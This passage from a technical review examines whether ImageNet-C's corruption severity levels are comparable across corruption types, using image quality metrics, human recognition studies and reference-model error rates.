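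High correlations within each corruption type also wouldn't show that a metric can compare noise with blur. A metric could put the noisy images in the right order, and the blurred images too, but score every noisy image 0.5 too low. Its rank correlation would be perfect within each type, but it would match noisy images to the wrong blurred ones.

### Disagreement on ImageNet-C itself

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared metrics on ImageNet-C by converting every corruption into an equivalent amount of Gaussian noise. For level 3 fog, for example, they took a metric's average score, then added noise to the clean images at 40 strengths, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.60. The equivalent noise was the strength whose average score was closest to the fog's. This method gives all 75 conditions a common unit, and if every metric measured the same thing, each condition would have the same equivalent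 noise under all of them.

Under LPIPS, fog was equivalent to much less noise than under multi-scale SSIM or PIM. PIM, the researchers' own metric, learns from pairs of video frames a thirtieth of a second apart and uses no human ratings. Anyone matching fog to noise would therefore get a different severity depending on the metric they picked.

Bhardwaj and colleagues thought LPIPS was not sensitive enough to fog, and suggested this was because it relies on a classifier, which ought to ignore overall changes in lighting. But ignoring fog could be an advantage when measuring recognizability.

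Multi-scale SSIM was more sensitive than the other metrics to changes in geometry, including ImageNet-C's elastic transformation and two corruptions that the researchers added, a small shift and a zoom. The zoom enlarges the picture and is different from ImageNet-C's zoom blur. A two-pixel shift, which a person would hardly notice, lowered the scores of many images to 0, the worst possible.

Even two versions of LPIPS gave different results. One uses AlexNet's responses directly, and the other adds a layer fitted to human quality ratings. The added layer lowered the noise equivalents of all but three corruption types, so fitting a metric to human ratings can change how it scores noise relative to other corruptions.

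The same researchers also compared the metrics with human judgments on other images. In one test, people saw an original and two degraded versions and picked the version more similar to the original. Multi-scale SSIM matched 63% of these judgments, the fitted LPIPS 70% and PIM 69%, while people agreed with one another 74% of the time. LPIPS therefore comes close to the level of agreement between people, but it still scores fog differently from PIM.

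Another test compared each metric's ranking of image compression methods with a human ranking. A perfect metric would have a correlation of 1 if its high scores mean good quality, or -1 if they mean bad quality. LPIPS, for which lower scores are better, had a correlation of -0.85. PSNR, for which higher scores are better, had a correlation of -0.14, although it reached 0.69 on TID2013. A metric that does reasonably well on one set of degradations can therefore fail on another.

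*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (Wickrema, Leary and colleagues, 2025) tested how well PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim separate the severity levels within a corruption type, using 750,000 ImageNet-C images from 200 classes. DreamSim is a newer, learned metric that puts more weight on the objects in a scene and their arrangement.

DreamSim's scores fell steadily with severity in 10 of the 12 corruption types that Wickrema and colleagues discuss. The exceptions were elastic transformation, whose settings are irregular, and fog, where the score levelled off. Wickrema and colleagues remark that the foggy images also look much alike across levels, which fits ImageNet-C's settings, where the amount of fog is identical at levels 3 and 4.

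They also report that PSNR hardly separates the severity levels of any corruption except brightness. But Becker and colleagues found that PSNR fell by nearly 12 dB between level 1 and level 5 noise, almost as much as for brightness. The difference may come from rescaling. PSNR has no upper limit, so converting it to a 0-to-1 score requires an arbitrary ceiling, and a high ceiling makes the levels' scores closer together.

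Wickrema and colleagues often describe DreamSim as agreeing with human judgment, but they rely on examples and collected no ratings of the ImageNet-C images. More usefully, they corrupted either the foreground or the background of about 500 photographs and found that DreamSim's score dropped more for foreground damage, while the other three metrics depended mainly on how much of the picture was affected. SSIM, for example, penalizes snow covering a toucan about as much as snow covering the sky behind it, although only the toucan matters for the label.

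### A bad picture can still be a useful one

Image quality metrics disagree partly because they are imperfect models of how people judge quality. Even a perfect model would not fully predict recognition, because an obviously degraded picture, such as a foggy one, can still be easy to recognize.

Rouse and Hemami, in *Natural Image Utility Assessment Using Image Contours*, distinguish between asking viewers to rate how closely an image resembles its original and asking them to rate how useful it would be as a substitute. People generally tolerate degradation as long as they can still use the image for what they need.

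In human experiments for *Estimating the usefulness of distorted natural images using an image contour degradation measure*, Rouse, Hemami and colleagues (2011) found that quality ratings did not accurately predict an image's usefulness, so even a metric that estimated quality accurately would not estimate usefulness accurately. They proposed a measure based on how much the corruption damages the image's contours.

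In *Analyzing the role of visual structure in the recognition of natural image content*, Rouse and Hemami (2008) looked for a link between the image structure that SSIM measures and what people can recognize. According to a grant summary on Grantome, an index of research grants, the researchers next planned to find recognition thresholds, defined as the most degraded images that still allow recognition, and to measure usefulness on a scale whose low end is the threshold.

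Ordinary quality metrics are not anchored to the point where human recognition fails. An image with an SSIM of 0.2 could easily be recognizable under noise but not under the contrast corruption. A scale anchored to each corruption's recognition threshold would at least have the same meaning at its lower end for every corruption.

Simpler image statistics have the same limitation. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested programs that look for missing people in drone photographs. They used nine corruption types at three levels each and, for eight of the types, checked that a chosen statistic moved steadily in the right direction from level to level. For smoke and dust, the statistic was RMS contrast, the standard deviation of brightness across the image.

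At the strongest level, smoke and dust had nearly the same contrast, 0.0475 and 0.0489. Yet one detector, YOLOv11, found 39% of the people in the smoky pictures and only 6% in the dusty ones. The smoke is neutral grey, while the dust is brown, has a different spatial pattern and includes coarse grains near the lens. Any of these differences could affect detection, and contrast does not measure any of them directly.

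The comparison is weakened by taking the contrast values from 20 images in one drone collection and the detection rates from another. It also doesn't show how well people would do. Still, a more than sixfold difference is hard to explain by slightly different contrast, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani explicitly warn against using their statistics to equalize difficulty across corruption types.

Rain was the exception, because the researchers could find no statistic that worked. They considered edge strength, but rain streaks add edges while the accompanying haze removes them, so the measure could rise or fall as the rain got heavier. Snow in ImageNet-C might pose the same problem for a metric based on contours.

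### Quality scores and network accuracy

Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, asked whether quality scores predict how well networks classify ImageNet-C. In their causal diagram, the image determines both its quality score and the network's answer, but neither of these affects the other. The score is a useful predictor only if the metric and the network respond to some of the same features.

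Their formal argument, that quality and accuracy are independent once the image is given, is weaker than it sounds. A metric and a network each produce a fixed number for a given image, so the statement holds even for two scores that rise and fall together across a whole collection. Their measurements are stronger evidence.

Averaged over each of the 75 conditions, four quality metrics had Spearman correlations of 0.01 to 0.43 with the accuracy of three networks. These metrics score an image without using its original, unlike PSNR, SSIM, VIF and LPIPS. For individual images, some of the scores were slightly better than chance at separating correct from incorrect answers, and others were no better than chance.

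Drenkow and Unberath then replaced the measure of general quality with a score tied to the task. They used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to compare each image with the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The score was the probability CLIP assigned to its best match, whether or not the match was correct. Across the 75 conditions, the correlation between this score and each of the three networks' accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.96.

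The gain came from taking into account the task the image has to serve, the same distinction that Rouse and Hemami draw for people. But CLIP's confidence measures how hard the images are for a classifier, and it can stand in for human difficulty only if the same images are hard for networks and people. It was also much less informative about single images than about averages over 50,000 of them, so it would be poor at identifying which photographs in a condition no longer have a recognizable object.

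These results show that an established quality score can be nearly unrelated to recognition accuracy across the conditions in ImageNet-C. PSNR and SSIM may do better, since they can compare each image with the original.

### Which comparisons a metric can support

The safest use of a metric is to compare two versions of the same corruption, because both contain the same kind of error and most of the metric's biases cancel out. If one program's level 3 defocus blur has a higher SSIM than the official files on the same photographs, that program's blur is probably milder. A researcher should then check whether the blur size or the order of cropping and corrupting differs.

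Metrics can also help check the levels within one corruption type. A plateau like DreamSim's on fog is a good reason to inspect the settings. An apparent reversal should be interpreted more carefully, because the level 2 elastic transformation has a larger pixel error than level 5 but isn't necessarily harder to recognize. Equal steps in a metric also don't necessarily match equal changes in human accuracy, which may hardly change over two levels and then fall sharply.

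A metric can also reasonably be used to compare closely related corruptions, such as Gaussian and shot noise. Both add fine, random speckle, so a metric that overstates the severity of one probably overstates the severity of the other by a similar amount.

An image quality metric can at most roughly match the visible change from fog and pixelation, or from noise and blur, and it is wise to check the match with a second metric. Showing that two corruptions reduce recognition equally requires human data. Researchers could plot people's accuracy against the metric separately for each corruption type. If the curves coincided, a given score would mean the same loss of accuracy for each type, and the metric could replace human testing at other strengths of those corruptions. Otherwise, each type would need its own conversion, as Oei and colleagues found when they had to give noise a separate SSIM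 target.

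## Do the five levels cover the same part of the human range for every corruption?

Two studies have placed human recognition and ImageNet-C's images on the same scale. How much of that scale the five levels cover depends on the corruption type, with nearly 60% covered for brightness but only a third for motion blur. The levels could still be equally hard for people, because human accuracy hardly changes over most of the scale.

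Visual change is a scale from 0, for an intact image, to 1, for an image with no usable information left. It equals 1 minus VIF, so at a visual change of 0.9, an estimated 10% of the information survives. Both studies plotted human accuracy against visual change separately for each corruption type, a check that is necessary before a metric can replace human testing.

### How much change people tolerate when looking for a car

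Hu and colleagues showed each picture to online workers for 200 milliseconds and asked them whether it contained a car. For each of eight corruption types, they corrupted 1,000 photographs at random strengths. Five people judged each corrupted version and five judged each original, and nobody saw both versions of the same photograph.

The aim was to find the human-tolerated range, the amounts of visual change over which recognition does not measurably decline. The researchers estimated it in four steps:

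1. Compute the visual change of every corrupted image and sort the images into intervals of equal width.
2. Smooth the accuracies with a spline, a flexible curve that reduces the effect of outliers.
3. In each interval, use a one-sided binomial test to compare accuracy with accuracy on the originals.
4. End the range where accuracy has dropped significantly, at the 5% level.

The paper's wording of the last step is ambiguous. Taken literally, it would end the range at the first interval where the probability of a drop is at least 5%, which is a much stricter rule. The description above follows the stated purpose of finding where human performance drops significantly.

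They also estimated a second range, over which people's answers stay the same as for the original, whether or not those answers are correct. The results for ImageNet photographs were:

| Corruption type | Accuracy holds up to | Answers unchanged up to |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
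| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness, but its table gives 0.87. Colour shift and colour jitter are not ImageNet-C corruptions.

People could still spot cars as well as normal when blur had removed an estimated 98% of the information, but their accuracy dropped once reduced contrast had removed 77%. At a visual change of 0.9, they would do worse than normal with contrast or frost and about as well as normal with blur or noise. The same amount of visual change can therefore be harder for people under one corruption than another, even though VIF is meant to follow human judgment.

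Some of the differences in the table may come from sample size. The range ends when a drop in accuracy becomes detectable, which depends on how many answers fall in the interval. If people get 95% of the originals right, an interval with 100 answers shows a detectable drop only when accuracy is 90% or lower. With 1,000 answers, a drop to 93.7% is detectable. Hu and colleagues drew the settings at random, so some intervals of visual change probably received many more images than others, and an interval with few images makes people look more tolerant. A recognition threshold with a fixed criterion, such as 75% correct, would not have this problem.

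The second column needs even more caution. Under frost, people's accuracy drops at 0.84, but according to the second column their answers stay the same up to 0.91. Accuracy on a set of photographs can't fall unless some answers change, so the two figures conflict, possibly because the columns use different baselines. The baseline for unchanged answers comes from the least altered 5% of the pairs, or about 50 photographs per corruption type. The figure of 0.28 for contrast may partly reflect an unusually easy set of 50.

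Hu and colleagues illustrate the frost numbers in a poster about the work. The frost is barely visible at 0.005. They call the change "reasonable" at 0.71 and label the picture not recognizable by humans at 0.96.

The ranges also depend on the photographs. When the researchers repeated the car task with the 32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10, the limit for accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.60 for JPEG compression, from 0.84 to 0.61 for frost, from 0.77 to 0.63 for contrast and from 0.87 to 0.78 for brightness. A small picture contains less detail, so losing the same share of that detail does more harm.

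Hu and colleagues argue that the ranges carry over to new photographs from the same collection. They drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found that both subsets' curves matched the full set's. This is weak evidence, because the full set contains both subsets, and the subsets must share at least a third of their images.

The car task is also easy because it has only two answers and a viewer can succeed by noticing a car-like outline. Viewers would surely tolerate a much smaller range of corruption if they had to tell one make of car from another.

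### A continuous measure with sixteen answers

Shen and colleagues extended this work to 16 everyday categories and 14 corruption types, with the same display time. Nine of the types come from ImageNet-C, and the other five are uniform noise, two more blurs and two colour changes. The more detailed figures below come from their 2024 preprint, which gives the same 7,718 participants and 14 types as their 2025 conference paper.

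They define visually-continuous corruption robustness as a viewer's average accuracy over the whole scale of visual change, where the viewer can be a person or a network. They estimate it as follows:

1. Choose a photograph and a corruption setting at random, with every setting in the allowed range equally likely.
2. Corrupt the photograph and compute its visual change.
3. Repeat this many times and sort the images into narrow intervals of visual change.
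4. Find the share of correct answers in each interval that has enough images.
5. Fit a monotonic spline, a smooth curve that can only fall, starting from the accuracy on clean images.
6. Take the area under the curve.

In symbols, the score is

R = ∫ s(v) dv, for v from 0 to 1

where s(v) is the height of the curve at visual change v. The scale has a length of 1, so the area equals the average height. For example, a viewer who scored 90% up to v = 0.8 and then fell in a straight line to 6% at v = 1 would get 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.48, or about 0.82.

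This method gives an interval with 5,000 images the same weight as one with 50, although the estimate from 5,000 images is more precise. An ordinary average over a benchmark's images gives the first interval 100 times the weight of the second.

### What ImageNet-C covers

Shen and colleagues then checked which parts of the scale ImageNet-C's images reach. They counted an interval as covered if it held at least 20 images. Here is the share of the scale covered by all five levels together, beside the coverage of the researchers' own test images:

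| Corruption type | ImageNet-C | Shen and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Frost | 44% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 38% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

Gaussian blur is one of ImageNet-C's four extra types, so the table covers eight of the main 15.

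The paper describes 40 intervals, but every figure is a multiple of 1/39, probably because the pseudo-code multiplies visual change by 39 and rounds down. This gives 39 intervals and a fortieth that contains only images with a visual change of exactly 1. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

An interval needs only 20 images to count as covered, which is 0.008% of the 250,000 that ImageNet-C has for each corruption type. The researchers' own sets had to meet the same threshold with only 50,000 images per type, which makes their higher coverage more impressive. Their coverage is still poor for shot and impulse noise, because the amount of noise rises very quickly with the setting and random settings seldom produce mild noise. For these two types, the lower part of each curve depends heavily on the spline and its starting point.

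Coverage also leaves out where on the scale the images fall. Shen and colleagues describe the position for a few types, which can be set beside the limits from the car task:

| Corruption type | Where ImageNet-C's images fall | Accuracy on cars holds up to |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mostly 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Defocus blur | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian noise | Almost all above 0.5 | 0.91 |

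All five levels of defocus blur are well within the range that people tolerated when looking for cars. Most of the brightness range is too, but Hu and colleagues found that it extends past the human limit. So if both studies computed visual change in the same way, people lose some accuracy on the car task with the brightest images but not with the most blurred ones. That would make level 5 harder for brightness than for defocus blur, at least for some photographs. But the yes-or-no car task may hide the effect of blur, because a blurred car keeps the outline that viewers need to answer.

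### What the missing mild noise does to an average

Almost no Gaussian noise images in ImageNet-C have a visual change below 0.5. A plain average over the five levels therefore covers the harder half of the scale and gives almost no information about how a network performs under slight noise.

This can reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose network A gets 70% of images right in the lower half of the scale and 30% in the upper half, while network B gets 60% and 34%. Over the whole scale, A is more accurate, with 50% to B's 47%. If all the test images come from the upper half, B is more accurate, with 34% to A's 30%.

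Shen and colleagues found a reversal of this kind among versions of ResNet-50. A version called SIN is more accurate than SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but scores lower on the continuous measure. SIN was trained only on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, while SIN_IN_IN was also trained on ordinary photographs. SIN_IN_IN's lead on the continuous measure probably comes from nearly clean images, which ImageNet-C's noise set lacks. Two other versions, NoisyMix and NoisyMix_new, score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but NoisyMix_new scores higher on the continuous measure.

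Hu and colleagues also report changes in ranking, but with smaller margins. On defocus blur, ResNet-50 ranks last of six networks by accuracy on ImageNet-C but fourth by how little accuracy it loses within the human-tolerated range. Another network, DeepAugment, falls from third to fifth. The networks only had to decide whether an image showed a car, so all of them got more than 99% of the benchmark images right. The losses of ResNet-50 and DeepAugment differ by 0.1 percentage points, or about ten images in 10,000, so chance could easily have produced the change in their order.

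### Where human accuracy turns down

For every corruption type that Shen and colleagues tested, human accuracy falls slowly at first and then much faster after a turning point. For uniform noise, this turning point is a visual change of about 0.8. For Gaussian noise, human accuracy also falls quickly between 0.8 and 1, and above 0.85 the three best networks are more accurate than people. The turning points and slopes differ between corruption types that look different, though the paper shows most of these only as plotted curves.

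The paper's comparisons with networks contain enough information to recover some human averages. One of its scores, the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI), is the share of the area under the human curve that also lies under the network's curve. Another, the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI), is the share of the network's area that lies above the human curve. Both scores involve the area under both curves, so

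human average = network average × (1 - MRSI) / HMRI

For ResNet-50 on glass blur, this gives a human average of 0.468 × (1 - 0.003) / 0.569, or 82%. The same calculation gives human averages of 84% for median blur and 81% for frost, and the scores of other networks in the paper lead to the same values. ResNet-50 averages 47% on glass blur, 53% on median blur and 43% on frost.

The human averages are high even though the scale ends in total loss of information, so people do well over most of it. The averages are also very close together, but frost and glass blur can still have different curves if accuracy starts to fall earlier for one and falls more steeply for the other.

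### Corruptions with similar human curves

Shen and colleagues found two groups within which the human curves did not differ significantly:

- Noise: shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform noise.
- Blur: Gaussian, defocus, glass and median blur, and a simple averaging blur.

Motion blur did not fit the blur group, and brightness, frost and the colour changes each had a curve of their own.

The researchers treated two curves as similar if their 83% confidence intervals overlapped. For two equally precise estimates, this is roughly the same as testing the difference at the 5% level. But overlap doesn't establish that the curves are equal. The study has about 5,000 answers per corruption type, or about 128 per interval of visual change. Near 50% accuracy, two types could differ by about 12 percentage points in one of these intervals before their confidence intervals separated. Smoothing across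 the intervals of visual change makes the comparison more sensitive, but it could still miss moderate differences.

If the curves in a group coincide, visual change can serve as a common scale for that group. A researcher could then compare the average visual change of level 3 Gaussian noise and level 3 shot noise to learn whether they are about equally hard for people. The settings in the code suggest that they are, and the two types have almost the same coverage.

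The levels within the blur group match less well. Defocus blur covers 54% of the scale and glass blur 33%, so their five levels cannot all match in visual change. People may find one blur harder than the other at the same severity level, even if they find both equally hard at the same amount of visual change.

Measuring a full human curve takes time, so Shen and colleagues suggest a quick test for finding more groups of corruptions that can share one. People see two corrupted images and judge whether the corruption is the same. If they do no better than chance, the researchers assume that one human curve will do for both types. Getting a statistically significant result for one pair took less than a minute, and the researchers report that the test cut the total experiment time from about 5.5 hours to 5 minutes. The test would not help with fog and pixelation, which anyone can tell apart,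 because, as the researchers acknowledge, two corruptions can look completely different and still affect recognition equally.

### Coverage of the scale and difficulty for people

A corruption type that covers more of the visual change scale is not necessarily harder, and its levels don't necessarily span more of the decline in human accuracy. For example, two hypothetical types could each cover 40% of the scale, one from 0.1 to 0.5 and the other from 0.55 to 0.95. If human accuracy starts to fall at 0.8 for both, the first type stays easy for people at every level, while the second goes from easy to nearly illegible.

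Low coverage can be harmless. The mild noise missing from ImageNet-C would be easy for people, so including it would add detail to the human curve only where accuracy is already high and leave the difficult part unchanged. It would still help in comparing networks, which start to fail at much milder noise than people do.

The coverage figures also pool the five levels, so they can't show whether level 3 of one type matches level 3 of another. For the corruption types with a human curve, a researcher could estimate human accuracy at each level without new human tests by computing each image's visual change, reading the expected accuracy off the curve, and averaging over the images at that level. The estimate would assume that accuracy depends only on visual change, but a small bird and a large dog with the same visual change may not be equally easy to recognize.

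Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, avoid the problem by building the scale from human accuracy itself. They convert accuracy p to log(p/(1 - p)), a form that stretches out differences near 0 and 100%, and define the score of a condition as

score = (average for corrupted images - average for clean images) / standard deviation for clean images

If people average 90% on clean images and 50% on corrupted ones, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is (0 - 2.2)/0.5, or -4.4. Two conditions with the same score are about equally hard for people, whatever the corruption looks like.

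Xu and colleagues applied this to 65 conditions from the human data in Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study, which had four people per condition. In seven conditions, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on unaltered images, and in eleven it was not significantly above chance. Xu and colleagues also found that people's mistakes were more alike across conditions of similar difficulty than across strengths of the same corruption type. This supports matching corruptions by human accuracy, but the conditions don't use ImageNet-C's settings, so their scores can't be applied to its levels.

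### The choice of equal weights

The continuous measure weights every amount of visual change equally, which is also a choice. If human accuracy starts to fall at a visual change of 0.8, 80% of the score comes from images that people recognize almost as easily as clean ones. Someone who wants to know how a network performs near the limits of human vision might prefer ImageNet-C's noise images, which are concentrated in the upper half of the range.

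The choice of weights can change which network scores higher. Shen and colleagues compared two sizes of the DeiT network on uniform noise. The larger one was more accurate up to a visual change of 0.8, but beyond that its accuracy dropped far below the smaller one's. Equal weights favour the larger network, while weights concentrated on severe noise would favour the smaller one. They note that other weights may suit other uses, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system that will work in the Arctic. Equal weights on visual change are no more natural than equal weights on five hand-picked settings, but they are explicit and the same for every corruption type.

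### The missing corruption types

The coverage comparison omits seven of ImageNet-C's 15 main corruption types: fog, snow, zoom blur, contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transformation. Hu and colleagues measured human tolerance for contrast and JPEG compression, but only in the car task. Neither study has a human curve for the other five.

Elastic transformation would need a different metric, because VIF compares corresponding positions and Shen and colleagues limit their method to corruptions that don't change the image's geometry. Fog and pixelation may well be measurable on the VIF scale, but the differences between contrast, frost and blur in the car task are a good reason not to apply another corruption's human curve to them.

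## Can severity be matched by model error instead?

Researchers can also call two corruptions equally severe when a chosen network, the reference model, makes the same number of mistakes on both. This method needs no human viewers or image quality metric, and two later benchmarks use it. But which corruptions count as equally severe depends heavily on the reference model. AlexNet has nearly the same error rate on defocus blur, glass blur, frost and fog, while the error rates of newer networks on these four corruptions differ by 16 to 21 percentage points.

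### What dividing by AlexNet's error changes

Hendrycks and Dietterich already use a reference model in ImageNet-C's corruption error. They divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's, because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet's average error is 81.9% on fog, for example, but 56.5% on brightness.

Suppose a benchmark has two invented corruption types, mist and glare, with these AlexNet error rates in percent:

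| Type | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 400 |
| Glare | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 |

A network that makes a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet gets a corruption error of 75 on either type, even though its error rate falls by 20 percentage points on mist and 10 on glare. The division therefore gives the two types equal weight in the final score. In a plain average of error rates, the same proportional improvement would count twice as much on mist.

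The division doesn't change the levels themselves. At level 3, AlexNet still misclassifies 80% of images with mist and 40% of images with glare. Level 1 mist is as hard for AlexNet as level 5 glare. The division can't correct this mismatch because it comes after the summing.

It also can't detect images that nobody can recognize. If level 5 mist hides every object completely, a network that gets all the other images right still has a corruption error of 100/400, or 25, on mist, compared with 0 on glare. AlexNet's error at that level is 100%, but it would also be 100% if people could see the objects clearly and AlexNet couldn't recognize them.

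### Does the choice of baseline matter?

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, which would make the score a plain average of error rates. This is true within one corruption type, because a shared reference rescales every model's error on that type by the same constant and can't change the models' order. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) makes this point about its own reference, a ResNet-18.

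It can change their order on the average, though. Take two networks with these average error rates in percent:

| Network | Mist | Glare | Plain average | Average after dividing by AlexNet's 80 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 30 | 45 | 75.0 |
| Q | 66 | 26 | 46 | 73.8 |

P ranks ahead of Q when the baseline is always wrong, and Q ranks ahead of P when the baseline is AlexNet. On the real benchmark, one percentage point of error on brightness changes the mean corruption error 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise, because AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise.

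AlexNet's errors also cap how badly a network can score. A network that is always wrong gets 108 on impulse noise and 165 on JPEG compression. SqueezeNet, a small network that is generally a little worse than AlexNet, scores 105 on impulse noise and 134 on JPEG compression.

Later papers have replaced AlexNet with many other reference models. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) uses ResNet-50, and *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, uses VGG16-BN. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, uses whichever model has the lowest accuracy on clean images. Scores from these papers can't be compared directly because each score depends on the reference model. For example, ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7 relative to AlexNet and, by definition, 100 relative to itself.

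### ImageNet-C-bar matches the average

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie used model error to choose new corruptions in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). They wanted to know whether training methods that do well on ImageNet-C also help with corruptions that look nothing like the ones in it. They had to hold difficulty fixed because the most distorted images would probably also be the most dissimilar, and a drop in accuracy might then only mean that the new images were harder.

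They built the new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, as follows:

1. Adapt 30 corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at 10 strengths.
2. For each corruption, form groups of five strengths whose errors on a baseline network are spread roughly as widely as those of ImageNet-C's five levels.
3. Combine groups from 10 different corruptions into a candidate benchmark, keeping it only if the baseline's average error is within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
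4. Sample 100,000 candidates and measure how far each is from ImageNet-C in the internal responses of a ResNet-50.
5. Repeat the search five times, and keep the 10 corruptions that add most to the distance.
6. Among the candidates made of those 10, take the one whose average error is closest to ImageNet-C's.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training has nearly the same overall error on ImageNet-C (58.1%) as on ImageNet-C-bar (57.7%). But the match doesn't extend to single corruption types. The network's error runs from 32.4% for sparkles to 84.7% for concentric sine waves, so level 3 sine waves are probably much harder for it than level 3 sparkles.

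Mintun and colleagues say the images remain interpretable to humans at all 10 strengths, but they don't describe testing this with viewers. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a study of how to make networks more robust to corruption.

### Continuously Changing Corruptions matches each mixture

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) matched difficulty much more finely. They studied test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives. Earlier tests strung together the level 5 images of all 15 corruption types. The types differ so much in difficulty that accuracy could drop either because the method was failing or because the next corruption was harder.

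Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image and gradually replaces one with the other. They interpolated the settings to get 21 levels per type, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. They measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 photographs for every combination. With 210 ordered pairs of types and 441 pairs of levels, this comes to 463 million corrupted images.

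The table of accuracies then guides the transitions. If a run is moving from motion blur to Gaussian noise, the program repeatedly weakens the blur or strengthens the noise by a quarter of a level, choosing whichever keeps accuracy nearer the target. There are three targets, and Press and colleagues report how ResNet-50 did on the finished benchmark:

| Version | Target accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy |
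|---|---|---|
| CCC-Easy | 34% | 34.1% |
| CCC-Medium | 17% | 17.3% |
| CCC-Hard | 2% | 1.5% |

These are averages, so individual steps can miss the target. Every transition in CCC-Hard passes through 41 settings, the most possible, so it must start with one corruption alone at level 5 and end with another, also alone at level 5. ResNet-50 gets 18.0% of ImageNet-C's level 5 images right on average, so its accuracy at most of these end points is probably well above the 2% target.

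The same table could supply matched levels for single corruptions. A researcher could look up the fog and pixelation settings at which ResNet-50 is right 34% of the time and call both level 3. Those levels would be equally hard for ResNet-50, to within a quarter-step.

### A different network gives a different scale

Press and colleagues call AlexNet "less pertinent" today, but any replacement will become outdated too. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, correctly classifies 42.0% of CCC-Medium images and 22.0% of CCC-Hard images. Images that ResNet-50 almost always misclassifies can therefore still contain plenty of usable information.

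A uniform gap between networks would do no harm, because every corruption would keep its place on the scale. Here are error rates in percent for eight of ImageNet-C's types:

| Corruption type | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Noise-trained network (2026) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 62 | 66.9 | 75.9 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 74 | 77.9 | 84.2 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 62 | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 54 | 69.4 | 63.0 |
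| Contrast | 85.3 | 61 | 79.8 | 82.4 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 55 | 58.9 | 67.0 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 55 | 62.2 | 86.4 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 55.1 | 45.0 |

The ResNet-50 column is AlexNet's errors multiplied by ResNet-50's published corruption errors. The fourth column, from *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), is for a network trained with injected impulse noise. Like the first two columns, it is an average over the five levels. CLIP's figures come from *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), though CLIP is older. CLIP's accuracy averages only 25.7% over all 15 corruption types, which may mean that the images were all at level 5, so its column is useful mainly for the order of the corruption types.

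The corruption types rank in broadly the same order of difficulty for all four networks. Brightness is the easiest type for every network, and the three kinds of noise are among the five hardest for each. The Spearman correlation between AlexNet's errors and ResNet-50's is about 0.84 over all 15 types. Between AlexNet and the 2026 network, it is about 0.75, excluding motion blur.

The middle of the order, which includes fog and pixelation, is much less stable. AlexNet and the 2026 network both err 10 points more on fog than on pixelation, ResNet-50 errs about equally on both, and CLIP errs 4 points more on pixelation. Whether level 3 fog is as hard as level 3 pixelation therefore depends on the network.

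CLIP's high error on elastic transformation is weaker evidence. Levels 1 and 2 of that corruption mostly skew the image, so comparing level 5 with an average over all levels exaggerates the difference.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows a fairer comparison because it reports both AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. AlexNet correctly classifies 8.4% of low-contrast images and 38.0% of elastically transformed ones, while the DINO network scores 52.4% and 52.9%. The two corruptions are almost equally severe for the DINO network but about 30 points apart for AlexNet. If the researchers trained the DINO network's final layer on corrupted images, that could explain part of the difference, but then a severity scale based on model error would depend on the training data as well as the network.

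Training can change how hard one benchmark is relative to another. Mintun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with several kinds of data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. One kind, Patch Gaussian, adds patches of noise. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 49.3%, but on ImageNet-C-bar only from 57.7% to 56.6%. The gap between the two benchmarks grew from 0.4 to 7.3 points.

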